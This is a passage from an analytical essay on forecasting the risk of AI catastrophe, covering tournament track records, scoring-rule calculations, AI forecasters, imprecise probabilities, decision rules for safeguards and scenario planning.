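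A conditional forecast still doesn't measure what a policy would achieve. Scott Alexander illustrates this with an election in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026). A bad economy may help the opposition win and then continue after the vote, so "if they win, the economy will be bad" can be true even if their policies do no harm. Similarly, rapid AI progress may be more likely when companies are racing each other, and racing could be dangerous in itself. The drop from 10% to 2% is therefore not a good estimate of how much risk a government would remove by slowing AI down.

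### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could grade 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and it published the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Superforecasters and AI experts had both badly underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. On three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, exam questions and reading comprehension, superforecasters had given the actual results chances of between 7% and 20%, and experts between 21% and 44%.

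If we multiply the ratios for all four questions, the results were about 65 times likelier on the experts' forecasts than on the superforecasters'. That overstates the case for the experts, because the same improvement in language models drove all four results. Still, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had again underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

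Across all 38 questions, though, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the experts by more. The experts forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters forecast $4.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

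Individual forecasters of both kinds also failed to beat two very simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts helped a lot, but even the medians didn't clearly beat the trend line. This fits a worry in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (2023) that people who practise on short-range questions learn that things change more slowly than they expect. That lesson could mislead them when they forecast decades ahead.

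The scores also didn't show which view of long-term risk to believe. The correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero. Learning that AI has progressed faster than superforecasters expected should move their overall estimate closer to the 1% they gave for a world with AGI, but it doesn't show whether that 1% is more accurate than the experts' 6%.

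Separate evidence shows that fine distinctions between probabilities can carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 geopolitical forecasts into the broad categories that phrases such as "likely" stand for, which consistently made the forecasts less accurate. This supports Alexander's preference for percentages over words, at least for questions on which forecasters have evidence and outcomes are known soon enough to grade the forecasts. But it can't show that anyone knows enough to distinguish a 0.38% chance of extinction from a 3% chance.

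### Catching someone who exaggerates small risks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records would fail even if there were plenty of outcomes to grade, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, predicting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does the same but never goes below 1%. F is clearly better, but they calculate that each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G.

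The calculation compares F's advantage with the effect of luck. Let ε be G's floor, 0.01. Only a share ε of the events have true probabilities below the floor. On those events F's expected advantage is roughly ε under the logarithmic score and ε² under the Brier score, so averaged over all events it is roughly ε² and ε³, respectively. Luck gives each forecaster's score a variance of about 0.1 per question, so an average over N questions has an error of about √(0.1/N). For that error to be smaller than F's advantage, N has to be around 1/ε⁴ (10⁸) for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ (10¹²) for the Brier score.

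These enormous numbers depend on F and G answering different questions, so that each has their own luck. If they answer the same questions, as rivals in a tournament usually do, most of the luck cancels out. Whenever the true probability is 1% or more, they give the same forecast and get the same score. Only the rarer events can separate them, and for those, under the logarithmic score:

- F's average advantage is about ε/4, or 0.0025 per question
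- the standard deviation of that advantage is about √ε/2, or 0.05

Over n such questions, F has a 95% chance of being ahead once √n × 0.0025/0.05 reaches 1.645, which happens at about 1,100 questions. Since only one event in a hundred is that improbable, F and G would need to answer about 110,000 questions of all kinds. Under the Brier score, the equivalent figures are about 800 improbable questions and 80,000 of all kinds. So a tournament of only improbable events could show that G is the worse forecaster with around a thousand questions.

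A track record can clearly show that a forecaster's numbers are wrong even without a rival forecaster for comparison. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 1,000 unrelated events that really have a one in a million chance each. They should expect about ten to happen, but almost certainly none will. If 1% had been right, the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 23,000.

It is thus hard but possible to detect that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, provided they do so on all subjects. Someone could be accurate about coups and earthquakes and still exaggerate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The election record is no reason to believe the claim about aliens. Similarly, a record on a thousand questions about other rare events wouldn't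 fully establish whether to trust a forecaster about AI.

They also suspect that the logarithmic score pushes estimates up, because it gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens. They conclude that an unsure forecaster should choose the high end of their range, but the best choice is the average. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should report about 0.5%, which looks high next to 0.01% but is their overall credence.

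### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions, which makes large tests more practical, and they now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary short-range questions. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a probable draw on the institute's own benchmark. That summer, Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*), and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. They had led by 20 points a year earlier. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

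It is unclear whether this skill extends to more unusual questions. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year, and it did. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander says he asked two AI forecasters how likely the US and China were to agree a treaty to slow AI down, a cause that his own movement was funding heavily. They gave it 1% and 2.2%. He remained hopeful because he thought such a question was probably outside what they are good at, but admitted that this was "a bad look".

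In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of AI catastrophe anyway, on a public dashboard. Its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) says that four leading models search the web and submit probabilities each week, and the dashboard shows the median. At launch the median chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are well above the expert panel's 2% and 5%, though the models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Because the models can read published human estimates, their forecasts are not a fully independent check on those estimates.

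The dashboard is a more promising way to build a relevant track record, because it also covers smaller harms, which would leave people alive to check the forecasts. These include epidemics caused by humans, cyber incidents and incidents involving misaligned AI, at several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. The expert panel answered a similar question in Wave 9. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2035. Forecasts like these will test judgement about harm from AI, which election forecasts can't do. But the record will grow more slowly than the number of forecasts suggests, because a single year without such harms would settle the questions at every level of severity at once.

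## What can be used instead of a single number?

A track record for forecasts of harm from AI will take years to build, and people have to make decisions before then. In the adversarial collaboration of 2023, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. Someone who sees no good reason to choose either figure, or one in between, could use the whole range, plan for several scenarios, or do without probabilities.

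### Keeping the whole range

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the idea of a range with a six-sided die. Suppose you have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one side has a star and at most four do, so the chance of rolling a star lies between 1/6 and 4/6. To get a single number, you have to assume something about the hidden sides. If they have the same proportion of stars as the visible ones, the chance is 1/3. If each is equally likely to have a star or be blank, it is 5/12.

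Lohn calls the lower figure Belief, which is the strength of the evidence for an outcome, and the upper figure Plausibility, which is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is ignorance. An expert on AI risk could therefore give three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the star, the corresponding numbers are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.

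Two experts can mean very different things by the same probability. Lohn calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing an expert's certainty that it will happen by the sum of that certainty and their certainty that it won't. An expert who answers 0.25 for catastrophe, 0.75 for no catastrophe and 0 for ignorance has a probability of 25%, and so does one who answers 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. But the first claims to know everything relevant, while the second has almost no evidence either way and finds catastrophe 99.7% plausible. Small changes in the second expert's answers could change the 25% a lot, since it is the ratio of two tiny numbers. Dividing that expert's ignorance equally between the two outcomes would give 49.9% instead.

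Combining experts' estimates causes similar trouble. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%, which is the chance that at least one of them has sound evidence (1 − 0.85 × 0.8). If they instead assign the remaining 85% and 80% to no catastrophe, their combined Belief is only 3% or 4%, depending on how the analyst treats their disagreement. Lohn accepts that these techniques can give strange results and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The brief's practical advice is more modest and easier to defend: officials who ask for a probability should also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

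*Should you go with your best guess?* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that you sometimes shouldn't have a best guess, whereas many Bayesians would say you should act on one whatever the evidence is like. For example, a pause in AI development might reduce the risk of extinction by giving safety researchers time to catch up. But it might also come too early, while AI systems are still too unlike the dangerous ones for the research to carry over, or it might hold back only the careful developers. After a lot of thought, you might be unable to say that a pause is more likely to help than to harm, or less likely, or exactly as likely.

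That differs from a credence of 50%, even one with low resilience. Suppose an open letter calling for a pause goes from 34,000 signatures to 40,000, and you take each signature as slight evidence for a pause. If your credence was exactly 50%, you now have to lean towards a pause, but if you couldn't weigh the main arguments against each other, you may still be unable to after a few thousand more signatures. DiGiovanni represents this inability with a set of probability distributions, each based on a different weighting of the arguments.

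Lewis argues that precise forecasts of geopolitical events do better than chance, so precise guesses about harder questions probably do too. DiGiovanni replies that giving a range is not the same as guessing at random, and that success in geopolitics does not show how much precision is justified in an unfamiliar field.

### Acting on a range

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and halves the chance of losing 100. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the safeguard saves 50*p* on average, so its expected gain is 50*p* − 1. It is worth buying if *p* is above 2%. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.12% to 20%, the choice depends on the decision rule used.

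| Rule | Probability used | Expected gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | Every value from 0.12% to 20% | −0.94 to +9 | Either is permitted |
| Worst case | 20% | +9 | Buy |
| Arithmetic mean of the two ends | 10.06% | +4.03 | Buy |
| Geometric mean of the two ends | 1.55% | −0.23 | Don't buy |

Under maximality, the rule DiGiovanni starts from, an option is preferable only if it does better on every probability in the set. Neither option does here. But buying the safeguard would be better across the whole range if it cost less than 0.06, and refusing it would be better across the whole range if it cost more than 10.

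Someone who follows the worst-case rule compares the worst expected results, a loss of 20 without the safeguard and 11 with it, and picks the option with the smaller loss. In this example, they behave exactly like someone who is sure the risk is 20%, so the sceptics' estimate has no influence. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, mentions another drawback, that the rule sometimes requires people to turn down free information.

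Averaging isn't neutral, since the two means in the table lead to opposite decisions. The same problem arose in a 2022 dispute about an essay entered in a contest on AI risk. The entrant asked 42 people for the probabilities of six steps leading to a catastrophe from an AI beyond human control, then combined answers from different people at random 5,000 times. The arithmetic mean of the results was about 9.6%, but the essay led with 1.6%, a geometric mean calculated from the odds. The safeguard is worth buying at 9.6% but not at 1.6%.

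Critics answered with a game in which you win if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair, and the other is equally likely to have a 98% or a 2% chance of heads, so your chance of winning is either 49% or 1%. You should bet as if it were 25%, the arithmetic mean, because over many such games you would win a quarter of the time. The essay's method would give about 9%. The critics also objected to mixing different people's answers, since someone who is optimistic about one step may well be optimistic about the others. Multiplying each person's own six answers gives means of 17.3% and 2.3%, and even the lower mean would narrowly justify the safeguard.

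The critics are right about how to bet when you know how much weight to give each possibility, but for p(doom) no coin toss sets those weights. If you think one of the two groups is right, the safeguard is worth buying as long as you give the concerned group at least a 9.5% chance of being right. Judging whether the chance is that high is easier than choosing a p(doom), though it still requires a probability.

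### Objections to ranges

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that permissive rules such as maximality let people refuse free money. Suppose your credence in rain tomorrow is the range from 10% to 80%, and someone offers you two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

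Taking both bets guarantees a gain of $5. But A is a good bet only if the chance of rain is below 60%, and B only if it is above 40%. Your range extends below 40% and above 60%, so maximality permits you to refuse A and then refuse B. Elga thinks no perfectly rational person who knew that both bets were coming would refuse both.

You could avoid the problem by always betting on the midpoint, 45%. Then a ticket that pays $100 if it rains would be worth exactly $45 to you. Elga points out that if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise credence, it is odd for it to justify a precise price.

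A better reply is to judge the two bets together. Taking both beats refusing both by $5 at every probability, so maximality rules out refusing both if you apply it to the whole plan. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) also defends the view that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. A difficulty remains once you have refused A. Taking B alone is better than nothing only at some probabilities, so you have to take it because you refused A, and Carr notes that it is controversial to let past actions affect what is rational now. This seems a minor problem for a government. A parliament that voted separately on a measure that pays off if AI is dangerous and one that pays off if it is safe could reject both, even if together they were sure to do good. It can avoid this by voting on them as a package.

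Carr's main objection to ranges is that their ends are as arbitrary as a single number. If the evidence is too vague to support 50%, it can hardly support a range of 20% to 80% over one of 20% to 80.001%. Giving extreme values less weight would avoid sharp ends, but the weights then look just like credences about which probability is reasonable, and averaging the probabilities by those weights produces a single number again. Carr would rather keep a precise credence and admit to being unsure whether it is the rational one. This position is coherent, but a government can't get a number from it, because Carr deliberately doesn't say which precise credence to have.

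DiGiovanni concedes that any exact range is partly arbitrary but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number. The arbitrariness matters much more under the worst-case rule than under maximality. Under maximality, the verdict on the safeguard stays the same unless the low end rises about seventeenfold or the high end falls tenfold. Under the worst-case rule, the high end sets the most you would pay for the safeguard, so raising it from 20% to 40% doubles that amount. The range from 0.12% to 20% is especially open to the charge of arbitrariness because its ends are the medians of two groups chosen for their disagreement, and some members of each group held more extreme views.

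The most practical objection to wide ranges is that they give too little guidance. DiGiovanni discusses an example from the philosopher Andreas Mogensen, who compared a charity that distributes malaria nets with one that grants wishes to sick children. The nets save lives, but they may also affect population growth, and through it natural resources, technology and the risk of extinction. Some reasonable ways of weighing these effects favour the nets and others don't, so maximality permits giving to either charity.

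DiGiovanni blames the aim of improving the whole future, because maximality works well for ordinary aims. For example, wandering blindly into traffic is a bad choice on any reasonable probability. When the range of probabilities doesn't settle a choice, you can turn to other moral reasons, such as a duty to stop harm happening now. For AI, those reasons might include people's right not to have a danger imposed on them and companies' freedom to build what they like. Officials can weigh these reasons, but people disagree about them at least as much as about p(doom).

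### Planning for scenarios

Planners often prepare for events without agreeing how likely they are. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of a conflict over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for even if they think it improbable. The report recommends using AI forecasts in the same way, to identify scenarios that are plausible, would matter a great deal and have had too little preparation.

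The report separates policies that make sense on any AI timeline from those that depend on one. Governments need technical staff and the ability to test AI systems whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict near-term safety requirements make sense if the timeline is short, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes sense only if it is longer. For policies that depend on the timeline, Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observable signs would make them reconsider. Examples include AI completing several-week software projects without help and the automation of more than half of AI research.

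The right sign to act on depends on the policy. A model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a security problem before anyone sells it, so security measures should be based on what AI can do in tests. Help for displaced workers can start when jobs are lost, but governments need to set up the funds and training programmes years earlier.

Sarma and colleagues advise against letting any of these signs trigger an automatic response, because it is hard to specify the right threshold or response in advance. They observe that AI has already passed professional exams and other remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. That is a reason to be cautious about thresholds, but also to doubt that a promise to reconsider will achieve much. A government could at least commit to making a public decision by a fixed date after the sign appears, without specifying in advance what it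 will decide.

Scenario planners still need to think about likelihood. In a scenario where the loss of 100 is certain unless someone acts, the safeguard saves 50 on average, so it looks worth buying at any price below 50. But it is worth only 10 if the risk is 20%, and only 0.06 if the risk is 0.12%. Sarma and colleagues warn that people can defend almost any precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

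Dividing a budget also implies a judgement about probability. Suppose the last million dollars could go towards preparing for advanced AI that arrives soon, where it would prevent a loss of 40 if that happens, or for AI that arrives late, where it would prevent a loss of 10. A planner who wants to minimise the expected loss and spends the money on the early scenario must think that scenario at least a quarter as likely as the late one. This is a weaker commitment than giving a percentage for each scenario, and other people can challenge it more easily.

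*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes making such judgements openly. One group would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and cost of each. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them and commission the next story. The aim is to turn unknown unknowns into events that somebody has at least imagined, and to counter the habit of assuming that the worst disaster so far is the worst possible.

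The proposal builds on a US government programme that asks insurers about imaginary terrorist attacks. In one scenario, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 o'clock on a Tuesday morning. The programme supports only half of the proposal, because it asked insurers to estimate the losses but not the probability. The probability of that exact attack is practically zero. To produce a useful probability, underwriters would have to consider all similar attacks, and someone would have to decide what counts as similar. Nobody can tell how many kinds of catastrophe the scenario writers have missed, either. The method seems better suited to finding out how bad an event would be, and what might stop it, than to calculating a p(doom).

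### Declining to quantify

The economist Tyler Cowen argued on his blog Marginal Revolution in 2023 that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of a technology as radical as AI, just as nobody at the start of printing or the fossil fuel era had much idea what would follow. He called extinction from AI a "distant possibility", like every other future people might imagine, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

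Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that it is a fallacy to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship 100 miles long approaching Earth, nobody would know what to expect, but that would be no reason to relax. History doesn't provide a reliable starting estimate either. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have failed to kill humanity, which suggests a risk near zero, but Alexander also counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%.

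Cowen also argued that destruction is easier to describe than survival, so people who spend a long time imagining the future talk themselves into pessimism. This could well bias estimates of the risk upwards, since nobody can list the defences that people haven't invented yet. But that is a reason to lower an estimate, and someone who uses it to dismiss the danger has to think the bias is large, which is also a forecast.

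Alexander's own rule, that total ignorance means a probability of 50%, is no more reliable, since the result depends on how you divide up the outcomes. If you apply it separately to extinction before 2050, between 2050 and 2100, and after 2100, the probabilities add up to 150%, though at most one of the three can happen. Alexander raises the same problem when other people count scenarios. He rejects the idea that if the starship's visit could end in a hundred ways and only one kills everyone, the risk is 1%, because there is no reason to think the hundred are equally likely. The same objection applies to his own split between "extinction" and "no extinction". His reply to Cowen still holds, because it depends only on the claim that ignorance doesn't make a risk small.

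Refusing to give a number doesn't settle what to do, because someone who refuses could either go ahead with the technology or ban it. If they want the best expected result and turn down the safeguard, they are acting as if the risk were below 2%.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that officials can act without a p(doom) by choosing policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. The safeguard fails this test because with no risk it costs 1 and achieves nothing. It would pass only if it had other benefits worth more than 1, such as better protection against ordinary hackers. The test is the opposite of the worst-case rule, since it judges every policy as if the risk were close to zero.

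One reply is that policies should also help if the risk is high. Letting anyone download a powerful AI model might be good for researchers and small companies if the risk is negligible, but nobody could recall the model if the risk turned out to be high. The testing capacity that RAND recommends is more likely to help in both cases. But a policy can help in both cases and be far too weak. Lowering a 20% risk to 19% would help, but would leave almost all of the danger in place. Whether a stronger policy is justified depends on how much to trust the 20% estimate.
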